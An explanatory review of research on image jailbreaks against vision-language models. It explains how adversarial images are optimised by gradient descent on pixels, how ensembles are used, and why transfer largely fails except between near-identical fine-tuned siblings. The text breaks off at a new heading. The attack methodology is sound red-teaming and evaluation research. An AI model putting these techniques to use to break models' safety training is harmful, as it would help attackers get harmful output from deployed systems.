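# Do image jailbreaks transfer between vision-language models that share a vision encoder?

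## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what it means for an attack to transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Examples include GPT-4V, Claude 3, Gemini and dozens of open models whose weights anyone can download. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. A person who holds a model's weights can often get round that training with an image jailbreak, a picture whose pixels an optimisation program has adjusted in small steps until the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Attackers do not hold the weights of most commercial systems, so attacking those systems this way depends on whether a picture made on one model also works on another. One might expect it to work at least between models that process images with the same component. Judging that requires knowing what the components are and how much two models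 have in common when they "share" one.

### From pixels to words

Most open VLMs are adapter-based. Their builders start with a vision encoder, which turns an image into feature vectors, and a language model, here called the language backbone. Someone else has already trained both. The builders join them with a small new network, the connector (some papers say projector or adapter). *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joins the CLIP encoder to the chat model Vicuna. Most later work copies this pattern, and the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal template.

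LLaVA-1.5, the successor model, has three parts, listed in *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024): a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder working at 336 pixels, a two-layer connector, and Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned copy of Meta's Llama 2. Software first pads a photograph to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and outputs one feature vector for each of the 576 patches. Vicuna cannot use these vectors directly, because their coordinates come from CLIP's training and have no relation to its own. The connector therefore maps each vector into Vicuna's embedding space, the space of vectors in which Vicuna receives words. The mapped vectors and the embeddings of the user's text form one sequence, from which Vicuna generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

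Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, write the whole chain as a composition of functions:

answer = LM( [ F(V(image)) ; embed(prompt) ] )

V is the encoder, F is the connector, LM is the language backbone, and the semicolon joins the two parts of the sequence. V outputs a fixed number of vectors, and F changes their width from the encoder's to LM's input width without changing their number.

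Every step from the pixels to the probabilities of the next word is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how a slight change to any pixel would change the probability of any given answer. Text cannot be adjusted by slight amounts in this way, because the model looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary that has nothing halfway between two words. The connector's outputs, however, can fall anywhere in the embedding space, including places where no word lies.

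Other designs include early-fusion models, which train from the start on images and text in a single shared token sequence instead of joining a ready-made encoder and backbone.

### What two models have in common when they share an encoder

Builders reuse a short list of parts. For the encoder they mostly take CLIP or SigLIP, whose makers trained them to match pictures with captions, or DINOv2, whose makers trained it without captions. For the language backbone they take Vicuna, one of the Llama models, Mistral, Qwen and the like. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, compiled the parts of many open models, and a few of their entries show how much the lists overlap:

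| Model | Vision encoder | Language backbone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Vicuna |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Vicuna |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Vicuna or FlanT5 |
| BLIP-2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | OPT or FlanT5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | Qwen Chat |

CLIP ViT-L/14 and EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 are separate networks with separate weights, although both names contain "CLIP". Two models share an encoder, in the strict sense, when both contain the same trained weights and neither developer changed them afterwards. Developers usually leave these weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout LLaVA's training. When Karamcheti and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder along with the rest of the model, performance fell markedly, most of all on tasks that require locating objects.

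If two models share a frozen encoder, they compute identical feature vectors from the same image, provided they resize it the same way and take the features from the same layer of the encoder. Some models pad a photograph to a square and others squeeze it into one, which produces different pixels. Some models concatenate the features of SigLIP and DINOv2 patch by patch, so they share only half their visual input with a model that uses SigLIP alone.

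The guarantee does not extend past the encoder. The connector always starts from random weights, and its training pushes it only towards vectors that its own language backbone can use. Sharing a language backbone guarantees less than sharing an encoder, because developers usually fine-tune the backbone on image conversations. After this fine-tuning, two VLMs "based on Vicuna" have different language weights, even though they started with the same ones.

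### One training stage or two

Each training example for a VLM consists of an image, a prompt and a target answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. Training methods differ in which weights they update and when.

Two-stage training starts with the connector. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model, Vicuna, and trained the connector alone on 595,000 captioned images. They describe this stage as training a visual tokenizer to suit the frozen language model. In the second stage, they trained the connector and language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images. LLaVA-1.5 kept the two stages, with 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second. *ViCA* (2026), which changes how text and image vectors interact inside the language model, still uses LLaVA-1.5's data and two stages.

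One-stage training skips the first stage and trains the connector and backbone together from the start. Karamcheti and colleagues compared the two recipes on otherwise identical models and found that skipping the first stage slightly improved performance across their twelve benchmarks and reduced training compute by 20 to 25%. They used the one-stage recipe for the rest of their Prismatic models, a family that much of the later research on transfer uses.

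One-stage and two-stage training produce models that perform about equally well on ordinary tasks, but the finished weights differ. In two-stage training, the language backbone starts to adapt when the connector already produces usable vectors, while in one-stage training it starts when the connector's output is still noise. Two models can therefore share an encoder, a backbone and even the connector's random starting values, and score about the same, yet pass the image into the language backbone in different ways.

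### The vocabulary of attacks

Making an image jailbreak is training turned round. The weights stay fixed and the pixels move. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a set of harmful requests, each paired with a compliant response, and search for the one image that minimises

loss(image) = − Σ log p( response | request, image )

with the sum running over all the pairs and, if the attack uses several models, over all of those too. The set of models is then called an ensemble. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and hence to gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs.

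An attack is universal if one input works across many different requests. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimised an image only to make a model produce 66 derogatory sentences. Given that image, the model also complied with requests on very different subjects, including violent crime.

An image transfers if it is optimised on one model, the source (some papers say surrogate), and also works on a target model that played no part in the optimisation. An image can be universal, meaning that it works across many requests, without transferring to another model. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) uses "context transferability" for an image that works for new user inputs on the same model, which this report calls universality, and "model transferability" for what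 this report calls transfer. In most transfer experiments the target is also an open model, but the researchers don't use its gradients, so that it can stand in for a closed one.

### Why a success rate needs a baseline

Papers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge, human or automatic, counts the attack as successful. Taken alone the figure can mislead badly. Suppose a researcher tries an optimised image on two target models, with 200 harmful requests each, and then repeats the requests with an ordinary holiday photograph. The numbers are invented:

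| Target model | Harmful answers, ordinary photo | Harmful answers, optimised image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 (24%) | 50 (25%) | 1 point |
| B | 2 (1%) | 20 (10%) | 9 points |

The image has a higher ASR on A than on B, but while it did affect B, it probably had no effect on A. A answers about a quarter of the requests whatever the picture, and the 1-point gap between that rate and its ASR is well within chance, since the standard error of such a difference is around 4 points with 200 requests. Seeing this difference between the models requires the no-attack baseline, which is the rate of harmful answers without any optimised input.

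High baselines are common among adapter-based models because fine-tuning on image conversations can weaken the language backbone's refusals. Bailey and colleagues gave an unaltered picture of the Eiffel Tower to a LLaVA model built on the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2, and it complied with 4% of harmful requests. They suspect that LLaVA's fine-tuning had undone some of the safety training. Their optimised images raised compliance to as much as 92%, so the baseline hardly matters in this case. Other models start from backbones with no safety training. In the LLaVA-1.5 data mixture, the only examples of refusal are in a subset of 40,000 text-only conversations. When Karamcheti and colleagues left that subset out, a model built on the plain Llama 2 gave openly racist answers to racist prompts.

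In transfer experiments the effects are small, so the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their image jailbreaks transferred to several other VLMs, but Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this. The reported attack success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack, and random sampling of answers alone moved their rates by 10 points either way. Niu and colleagues had published no baselines, and they counted an answer as a success if it did not open with one of a list of refusal phrases, so gibberish passes. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the showcased requests with no image, it wrote nearly the same harmful text. They offer these points as conjectures about why the two results disagree. A single repeated request is weak evidence, but the missing baseline is a real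 flaw. Later work has tended to include the baseline in the score. For example, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports the change from the unattacked model.

### Why researchers expected transfer in 2023

The expectation came partly from older work on image classifiers. Researchers had known for about a decade that a small change to an image, computed on one classifier, often makes a separately trained classifier err too. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised nonsense-looking text suffixes on open language models and reported that the same suffixes jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. At the time, this result suggested that jailbreaks also transfer between models, though researchers have since disputed how well such suffixes transfer.

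Meanwhile, images looked easier to attack with than text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested the best text attacks of the day, which predated Zou's, on models with and without safety training. The stronger of two attacks drew toxic output from GPT-2, an old model with no such training, in up to 84% of cases, and from Vicuna in no more than 8%. Altered images easily made open VLMs produce toxic text. Qi and colleagues attributed the difference to the size and smoothness of the space an attacker can search. In MiniGPT-4, a small image takes up 32 positions in the input sequence and has about 10^362507 possible pixel settings, while 32 words of text have about 10^128 possible combinations. A comparable text attack took them twelve times as much computation as the image attack.

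Carlini and colleagues constructed test cases in which a successful adversarial text was certain to exist, and the attacks available at the time still failed to find it. A failed attack may therefore reflect a weak search more than a robust model. The same applies to failures of transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues report many of these but explicitly do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

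Early evidence on transfer was mixed. Qi and colleagues reported that their images transferred among MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, though Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted that result as more toxic output on the other models rather than full jailbreaking. Bailey and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, found no transfer between LLaVA and BLIP-2. They optimised an image on each model to make it print one fixed sentence, and neither image ever worked on the other model. Following Zou's example, they then optimised a single image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It worked in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

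That test was strict because an answer counted only if it matched the target sentence exactly, while a jailbreak can succeed with many different harmful answers. BLIP-2's loss on the target sentence still fell during the optimisation, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the image had some effect on a model it was never fitted to. Bailey and colleagues took this as a sign that larger ensembles might achieve transfer.

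## The 2024 study of forty models

Bailey and colleagues had looked for transfer among three models and suspected that attacking more models at once might produce it. Two of them then joined a much larger study by Schaeffer and colleagues, a team of sixteen from Stanford, Anthropic and elsewhere, who attacked and evaluated more than 40 open VLMs. The team released its results in July 2024 and published them at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Each image jailbroke the model or models it was optimised on, but almost none jailbroke any other model. The few that did worked only on near copies of the model they were optimised on.

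### The loss

Written out in full, the loss that the attack minimises is:

loss(image) = − log ∏ₙ ∏ₘ pₘ( responseₙ | requestₙ, image ) = − Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ( responseₙ | requestₙ, image )

The index n runs over the harmful requests used for the optimisation, and m over the source models. Each request has a target response that Schaeffer and colleagues call harmful-yet-helpful, meaning that it is both harmful and of practical use to someone with bad intentions. The term pₘ is the probability that model m generates exactly this response given the request and the image. Because a VLM generates one token at a time, pₘ is itself a product with one factor for each token. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and the minus sign gives a likely response a small loss.

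When there are several source models, summing logarithms makes the optimisation favour images that work on every model over images that work very well on one. The quantity −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a single model that gives the target response almost no chance can dominate the sum. In an invented example with two source models and one response, an image that produces probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 has a loss of 9.3, while an image that produces 0.3 on both has a loss of 2.4.

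No term in the loss keeps the image close to its starting picture. Schaeffer and colleagues began some runs from random noise and others from a photograph, and the choice did not affect the results.

### Models that differ in one part at a time

Testing whether a shared encoder or a shared language backbone helps an image transfer requires models that differ in only one part. VLMs from separate developers usually differ in every part, so Schaeffer and colleagues worked mainly with Prismatic, which Karamcheti and colleagues had designed for controlled comparisons. Karamcheti and colleagues first reproduced LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then experimented with encoders, language backbones and training data, changing one choice at a time. They also fixed the random starting values and the order of the training examples so that luck in training would not affect the comparison.

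Schaeffer and colleagues also had practical reasons for using Prismatic. Its code makes it easy to compute gradients with respect to the input image, which takes much more work with other VLM code. Its training code is also public, and they used it to build 18 more models because most earlier research on image jailbreaks had used the same few VLMs, built on older language models that often had no safety training.

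The 18 models pair each of six language backbones with each of three encoders. The backbones are Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct, Mistral Instruct, Phi 3 Instruct and two sizes of Gemma Instruct. The encoders are CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2. Some backbones, including Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3 Instruct, had gone through safety training as language models. None of the 18 models had further safety training after becoming VLMs.

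### The requests and the judge

Schaeffer and colleagues used three sets of requests and responses, partly to check whether the choice of text affects transfer:

| Text set | Content | Pairs for optimising | Pairs for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Zou and colleagues' set; every response opens with "Sure" and restates the request | 416 | 104 |
| Anthropic HHH | Provocations written by people, with responses edited by hand | 416 | 104 |
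| Generated | Requests and responses written by language models on 51 harmful topics | 48,000 | 12,000 |

AdvBench alone would be a weak test, because an image could reach a low loss on it by making the model open with "Sure" and repeat the question, even if the model then wrote nothing useful. The responses in the generated set have actual content. Claude 3 Opus wrote the requests but consistently refused to write the responses, so Llama 3 Instruct wrote them. Claude then rated each pair for harmfulness, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating, discarding 20 to 70% depending on the topic.

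The researchers measured success in four ways. One was the loss on the test pairs, which takes little compute but only measures how likely the model is to give the exact target response, so it misses equally harmful answers in different words. For the other three, they sampled answers from the VLM and had a language model judge them. LlamaGuard 2 and the HarmBench classifier often disagreed with the researchers' own reading of the answers, so the published results use the loss and the third judge, Claude 3 Opus.

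Claude first described how harmful and how helpful an answer was, then rated it from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful-yet-helpful). The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so their percentages are average ratings, not attack success rates in the usual sense. A score of 15% corresponds to an average rating of 1.6 out of 5, which could come from a few fully harmful answers or many slightly harmful ones.

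### Thirty source models, one at a time

In the first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images separately on each of 30 models. These were 14 of the newly built models, the two LLaVA-1.5 reproductions, 12 models built on the plain version of Llama 2, and two VLMs from outside Prismatic, Qwen-VL-Chat and DeepSeek-VL.

The attack jailbroke every source model in fewer than 500 gradient steps, and safety training in the language backbone did not slow it down. The researchers then tried the images on the other models. Their charts plot each target's score with the starting image against its score with the optimised image, so a target that the attack did not affect lies on the diagonal. The sources rose far above the diagonal, while the targets stayed close to it. This held for all three text sets, whether or not the source and target shared an encoder or a language backbone.

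The charts list the same 30 models as sources and as targets, which gives 870 pairs in which the source and target differ. According to their labels, 11 of the models use CLIP alone, 9 use SigLIP alone and 8 use SigLIP combined with DINOv2. The source and target therefore share an encoder in 238 pairs. In 12 of these, they also share a language backbone, because the plain Llama 2 models come in two versions for each encoder and size.

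These 238 pairs are the most direct evidence on whether a shared encoder is enough for a jailbreak to transfer. The optimised images were square, so differences in how models pad or squeeze images do not matter. As long as two models process images at the same resolution, the target's encoder produces exactly the feature vectors that jailbroke the source. Yet when the target's connector and language backbone receive those vectors, the target answers much as it did before. So whether an image works as a jailbreak must depend heavily on what happens after the encoder.

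The experiment rules out large effects, which are the ones an attacker would want, but it could have missed small ones. Random sampling alone moved the scores by about 10 points either way, so an image that raised a target's score by three or four points would have been hard to tell from one that had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the result in one place as no transfer to any other model and in another as "little-to-no transfer".

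### Eight source models at once

Research on image classifiers, and Zou and colleagues' work on text, had suggested that an attack transfers better when the attacker optimises it on several models together. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image against each of three different ensembles of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, including on requests not used in the optimisation. No image jailbroke a model outside its ensemble, even when the researchers continued the optimisation for much longer.

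Breaking eight models at once took about as many gradient steps as breaking one, and the loss settled at the same level, though each step took more computation because the gradient had to pass through all eight models. Together with the failure to transfer, this result reveals a good deal about what the optimisation finds.

The equal step counts do not seem to come from a weakness that all the models share. If they did, an image that exploited the weakness in one model would exploit it in the other seven, so eight models would take no more steps than one. But such an image should also work on a ninth model, and the images did not. The images from the first experiment should also have worked on many models besides their source, but they worked on few, if any.

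The search did not slow down or stop at a higher loss with eight models. It should have done one or the other if each model had its own weaknesses and only a few images could jailbreak all eight.

Both observations make sense if each model has its own weaknesses and an enormous number of images exploit them. The optimisation can then find a single image that exploits a different weakness in each of the eight models. An attacker who adds a ninth model to the ensemble can jailbreak that model too, but the image still doesn't transfer to models outside the ensemble.

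This also undercuts the usual reason for using an ensemble. The attacker optimises an image against many models in the hope of ruling out images that rely on the peculiarities of one model, leaving only those that exploit something general. If eight models rule out few images, the optimisation need not find anything general. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that an image has too many adjustable values for eight models to pin it down. Whether eighty or eight hundred models would be enough is an open question, and testing it would take a lot of compute.

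### The dispute over an earlier claim of transfer

Five months earlier, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, had reported "strong model-transferability" from essentially the same loss. They optimised images against two versions of MiniGPT-4 built on Vicuna, then added a third built on Llama 2. They used 25 AdvBench requests for optimisation and 100 others for testing. With the three-model ensemble, they made two images from different random starts and reported both the average of their scores and a combined score, which apparently counts a request as a success if either image works.

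| Target | Two sources, one image | Three sources, one image | Three sources, average of two images | Three sources, two images combined | Directly harmful answers in the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 49% | 55% | 42% | 59% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 34% | 41% | 30% | 59% | 25% |
| InstructBLIP | 23% | 24% | 19% | 33% | 6% |
| LLaVA | 24% | 25% | 21% | 28% | 28% |

Niu and colleagues give the combined figures in their introduction. The averages are 7 to 29 points lower. If the single image in the third column is one of the two, the other reached only about 29% on mPLUG-Owl2, against 55% for the first. Differences that large between two runs of the same attack make the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret. For example, Niu and colleagues conclude that adding the Llama 2 model to the ensemble improves transfer, but the largest gain is 7 points, on MiniGPT-v2,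 which also uses Llama 2. With 100 requests, that is about one standard error.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer several conjectures about why their results differ, and these are not equally strong.

They object that Niu and colleagues count as successes answers that mix a partial response with a description of the picture, and answers that merely repeat or rephrase the request. The last column of the table excludes both kinds, which lowers the success rate from 59% to 25% on MiniGPT-v2 and from 33% to 6% on InstructBLIP. The objection does not apply to mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA, where Niu and colleagues found no such answers.

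Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the scoring by refusal phrases, pointing to a script in the published code. In their own study, they required positive evidence that an answer was harmful and useful. The February 2024 text of the disputed paper describes a stricter rule than the script, under which an answer irrelevant to the request counts as a failure. The reported rates do not show which rule produced them.

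Another conjecture, that Niu and colleagues started the optimisation from a harmful picture, such as one of a grenade, is probably mistaken. Such a picture could make a model talk about weapons whatever the attack did. According to their paper, though, they used pictures of that kind in a separate experiment, and the images in the transfer test could start from plain grey.

The most serious problem is still the missing baselines. The 28% on LLaVA is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack, and the sampling noise in those measurements is larger than many of the differences that Niu and colleagues interpret.

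There is little reason to believe the jailbreaks transfer to LLaVA. On InstructBLIP, the directly harmful answers are too few to support a claim. If a shared encoder made jailbreaks transfer, InstructBLIP should have been an easier target than LLaVA, because it contains the same type of encoder as the MiniGPT-4 sources and LLaVA does not. The result on mPLUG-Owl2 is harder to dismiss. A weakly trained model could have a baseline near 59%, but mPLUG-Owl2 was not among the 30 models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked, so we can't tell from their measurements whether its baseline is that high.

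### A check by a third group

A separate group had already run a test that included the baselines. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (April 2024), Chen, Han and colleagues optimised images on MiniGPT-4 using the methods of Qi and colleagues and of Bailey and colleagues, then tried the images on five other VLMs. They used 1,445 harmful questions, far more than either of the other groups used in its AdvBench tests. Llama-Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, judged the answers.

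| Model | Question alone | With image, Qi and colleagues' method | With image, Bailey and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (source) | 9.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4V | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate on the source model more than tripled, while the rate on each target changed by less than 3 points. LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM are built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, as the source is, and this did not make the images much more effective. With so many questions, the 2.7-point rise on CogVLM is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. But the rate on Fuyu fell by a similar amount, and the baseline questions had no optimised image, so adding any picture might explain shifts of this size.

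Chen and colleagues also varied how far the attack could change the pixels. When they removed the limit, the success rate of Bailey and colleagues' method on the source model, MiniGPT-4, rose to 52%, but the rate on every target model stayed within a percentage point of its value in the table.

The scoring rule strongly affects the results for these same answers. When Chen and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, Fuyu scored 99.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 74% with no attack. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the rule would have wrongly suggested substantial transfer. Its success rate rose from 23% without an attack to between 41% and 43% with most of the optimised images, but the share of answers that Llama-Guard classified as harmful rose by less than half a percentage point. The increase in answers without a refusal phrase disappeared when the attack could change the picture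 without limit, so Qwen-VL-Chat was perhaps responding to the visible subject of the picture, which small changes leave intact.

These numbers show that refusal phrases alone are a very poor measure of harm. They also suggest that Niu and colleagues did not rely on refusal phrases alone for LLaVA, because their rates of 21 to 28% are far below the 74% that Chen and colleagues obtained that way on LLaVA's successor. The evidence is weak, since the models, questions and lists of phrases differ, but it favours the view that Niu and colleagues used the stricter rule described in the text of their paper.

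Chen and colleagues also tested FigStep, which uses no optimisation and displays the harmful request as written words inside the picture. It raised the rate on Fuyu from 9 to 35% and on Qwen-VL-Chat from 2 to 15%, so these models' resistance to the optimised images was not a general resistance to visual attacks. The result for GPT-4V is less informative because the optimised images leave the harmful question in plain text, and Chen and colleagues think that GPT-4V detected the harm there and refused.

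Their study is limited by its use of a single source model and by its judge, the first version of Llama-Guard, whose successor Schaeffer and colleagues found unreliable. But a biased judge would distort both the baseline rate and the rate under attack, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure.

### How far the result reaches

The models in the 2024 study refused harmful requests only weakly, which should if anything have made them easier to break. In two of the experiments on near-identical models, Schaeffer and colleagues measured average scores of about 15% and 30% with no attack. An image could still have raised these scores substantially, so the failure to transfer can't be explained by the models already answering everything.

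The effect on the source models is less clear. If a model rarely refuses, the optimisation can reach a low loss by shifting the wording and tone of its answers towards the target responses, without suppressing refusals. An image optimised on a VLM with thorough safety training would have to suppress refusals, and it might transfer better or worse. Schaeffer and colleagues included backbones with safety training and saw no difference, but they note that building a VLM can undo part of that training.

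The range of models is also narrow, despite their number. All but two of the 30 source models were trained with the same code, all 30 join a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model, and the Prismatic models among them have 13 billion parameters or fewer. The shared code makes the result more striking, since models trained so similarly ought to be good candidates for transfer. But the study includes no early-fusion models or commercial systems, and every model dates from 2024 or earlier.

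The study's most important limitation is that every experiment used the same kind of attack, gradient descent on the image's pixels with one loss. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more elaborate methods. They write that their findings "might have been significantly different" with another way of optimising the images, and some later attacks reportedly transfer across model families. They say they were "largely unsuccessful despite serious efforts" but do not claim that transfer is impossible.

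## Near-identical models and fine-tuned copies

After their image jailbreaks failed to transfer between ordinary VLMs, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for pairs of models so alike that one image might work on both. Images transferred between some of these pairs, but not between another that looks almost as similar. Comparing the two cases narrows down what a target must have in common with a source for an image to transfer, which a comparison of 30 unlike models could not do.

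Fine-tuned copies are also common outside the laboratory, since anyone can download an open VLM, fine-tune it for a particular purpose and deploy it. An attacker who cannot see the copy's weights can still see the original's. In 2025, another group tested whether jailbreak images made using Alibaba's public model Qwen2-VL also work on fine-tuned copies of it.

### Nine siblings

Schaeffer and colleagues used nine models from the Prismatic family. All nine start from the same CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna 1.5, and a connector with the same random starting values. The reference model was trained in one stage, with a single pass over LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. The other eight each differ from it in one way, with three using additional training data, four training for longer, and one using two-stage training.

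Training leaves the encoder unchanged, so any difference in how the nine models respond to an image must come from the connector or the language backbone.

The researchers first optimised an image on the reference model and tried it on three models whose training data also included LVIS-Instruct-4V, LRV-Instruct, or both. These are two further collections of instructions about images. On the judge's five-point scale, the average rating for harmful and helpful answers rose from about 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4 on the targets, and reached about 4.5 on the source.

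Random sampling moves these scores by about 10 points, so the effect is real. If the source also started at about 15%, the targets showed between a third and three fifths of its increase. The spread between 40 and 60% may reflect the different datasets, but sampling noise could account for much of it.

The loss on the targets fell only slightly, even though the judge's ratings rose a lot. The targets therefore probably gave harmful answers that were worded differently from the example responses, and the loss does not measure such answers. If so, the transfer was more of a general tendency to comply than of the specific text the attack aimed for.

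### An extra training stage

Schaeffer and colleagues next tested the two-stage model, whose connector trains alone on captioned images before joint training with the backbone. An image optimised on the one-stage reference model did not transfer to the two-stage model.

This target looks no more distant than the models with extra data. Both models start with identical weights in all three parts, and Karamcheti and colleagues found that the two procedures produce about equally capable models. Yet the image kept a good part of its effect on the models with extra data and lost it on the model with an extra training stage.

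### Later checkpoints of one model

Schaeffer and colleagues call this contrast a puzzle, and they investigated it by comparing versions of a model that differed only in length of training. They optimised an image on a model trained for one epoch (one pass over its training data), then tried it on checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model at 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data has 665,000 examples, so the 1.25-epoch checkpoint had processed about 166,000 more examples than the source model, and the 3-epoch checkpoint about 1.33 million more.

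The image worked best at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs, less well at 2 and worst at 3. The 3-epoch model scored about 40% with the optimised image and about 30% without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues saw fluctuations at least that large from random sampling alone, so the image may have had no effect by 3 epochs. They classify the experiment as partial transfer, which is fair for the nearest checkpoints, although a caption in their paper calls the images "ineffectual" against later checkpoints, which is fair for the farthest.

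They conclude that continued training changes a model's internal representations in a way that undermines transfer. This change can occur without new training data. The 3-epoch model has the same encoder as the source, and its connector and backbone are the source's, trained further on the same data.

Together with the experiment on 30 models, these results show how much two models can share without an image transferring between them:

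| What source and target shared | What differed | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Language backbone and connector | Little or no transfer |
| Encoder and original language backbone (plain Llama 2 models) | Other training choices | Little or no transfer |
| Encoder, original backbone and starting connector | A first training stage for the connector alone | No transfer |
| The same three parts and one-stage training | One or two extra datasets | Rise from about 15% to 40–60% |
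| The same three parts and the whole first epoch | A quarter or half epoch more | Strongest transfer among the checkpoints |
| The same three parts and the whole first epoch | Two more epochs | About 40%, against a baseline of about 30% |

Jailbreak images from a single source model transferred only to targets that had started from the same weights and gone through nearly the same training, and even then only partially. Sharing an encoder, an encoder and a language backbone, or even identical starting weights in all three parts was not enough.

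### Attacking several siblings at once

In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on one, two or eight siblings of a target model. For the pairs, they chose models as close as possible to the target. For example, when the target was the model trained for 1.5 epochs, they used the checkpoints at 1 and 1.25 epochs. When the target was the model trained with LVIS-Instruct-4V, they used the reference model and the model trained with both extra datasets. The ensembles of eight contained every model except the target.

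Transfer improved significantly when images were optimised on two models instead of one, and again when they were optimised on eight instead of two. With eight, the scores on models not used in the optimisation came close to the ceiling. The only exception was the two-stage model, to which no jailbreak transferred, even when the images were optimised on all eight related models.

Image jailbreaks optimized against eight dissimilar models together had not transferred to a ninth, so attacking more models is not enough by itself. That result suggested that dissimilar models each have their own weaknesses, whereas near-identical models seem to share many. An image that jailbreaks eight near-identical models is therefore more likely to exploit a weakness that a ninth also has.

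However, the experiment does not separate the number of source models from their closeness to the target. An image from the 1-epoch model had little or no effect on the 3-epoch model. The pairs used against the 3-epoch model included the checkpoints at 1.5 and 2 epochs, which are closer to it, and the ensemble of eight contained every earlier checkpoint. Some of the improvement may come from including one model very close to the target. Comparing the full ensemble with the closest model alone would show how much the other seven contribute.

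### Is the connector decisive?

The first stage of the two-stage model's training changes only the connector, so in effect the two models start joint training from different connectors. Jailbreak images do not transfer between them, so Schaeffer and colleagues think the way visual features enter the language model is probably critical to transfer.

The argument is convincing about where the difference between the models originates, but less so about where it lies after training. During joint training, the backbone adapts to the connector's vectors, so two models that start with different connectors also end up with different backbones. The image may fail because the target's connector maps the features to different vectors, because the target's backbone responds differently to the same vectors, or for both reasons. The study did not try the image again after swapping the two trained models'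 connectors. That test could help distinguish these cases, though a swapped connector might no longer work well with its new backbone.

The evidence also comes from only one encoder, one language backbone and one two-stage model. Repeating the comparison with SigLIP or a Llama backbone would test whether the result generalizes. Another useful control would be a one-stage model whose connector started from different random values. If images failed to transfer to that model too, a different starting point would be enough to prevent transfer. If they did transfer, something specific to the caption stage would be the more likely cause of the original failure.

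The amount of extra training is probably not the cause. LLaVA-1.5's first stage uses 558,000 examples. The 2-epoch model trained on 665,000 more examples than the reference model, and the 3-epoch model on 1.33 million more, yet the ensembles of eight jailbroke both.

The ensemble's failure against the two-stage model is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all eight sources had gone through one-stage training. When the 3-epoch model was the target, by contrast, the sources included other checkpoints from the same course of training. No other two-stage model was used as a source, so the experiment cannot show whether two-stage models resist jailbreaks transferred from any model or only those from one-stage models.

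There is also some evidence that one-stage and two-stage models share weaknesses. When the target was one of the other siblings, the ensemble of eight included the two-stage model, and the study's attacks always jailbroke the models they were optimised on. Some images therefore seem able to jailbreak the two-stage model and seven one-stage models together, although optimising on one-stage models alone does not produce them.

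Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that images transfer when the source and target models are "highly similar", but acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term. In practice, they apply it to models that differ in one detail of training. The two-stage model fits that description, yet no images transferred to it. If models instead count as "highly similar" whenever images transfer between them, the conclusion is true by definition and can't be used to predict transfer. A useful definition would be based on something researchers can measure before an attack, such as the distance between two models' weights or the similarity of their internal vectors.

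### Fine-tuned copies of a public model

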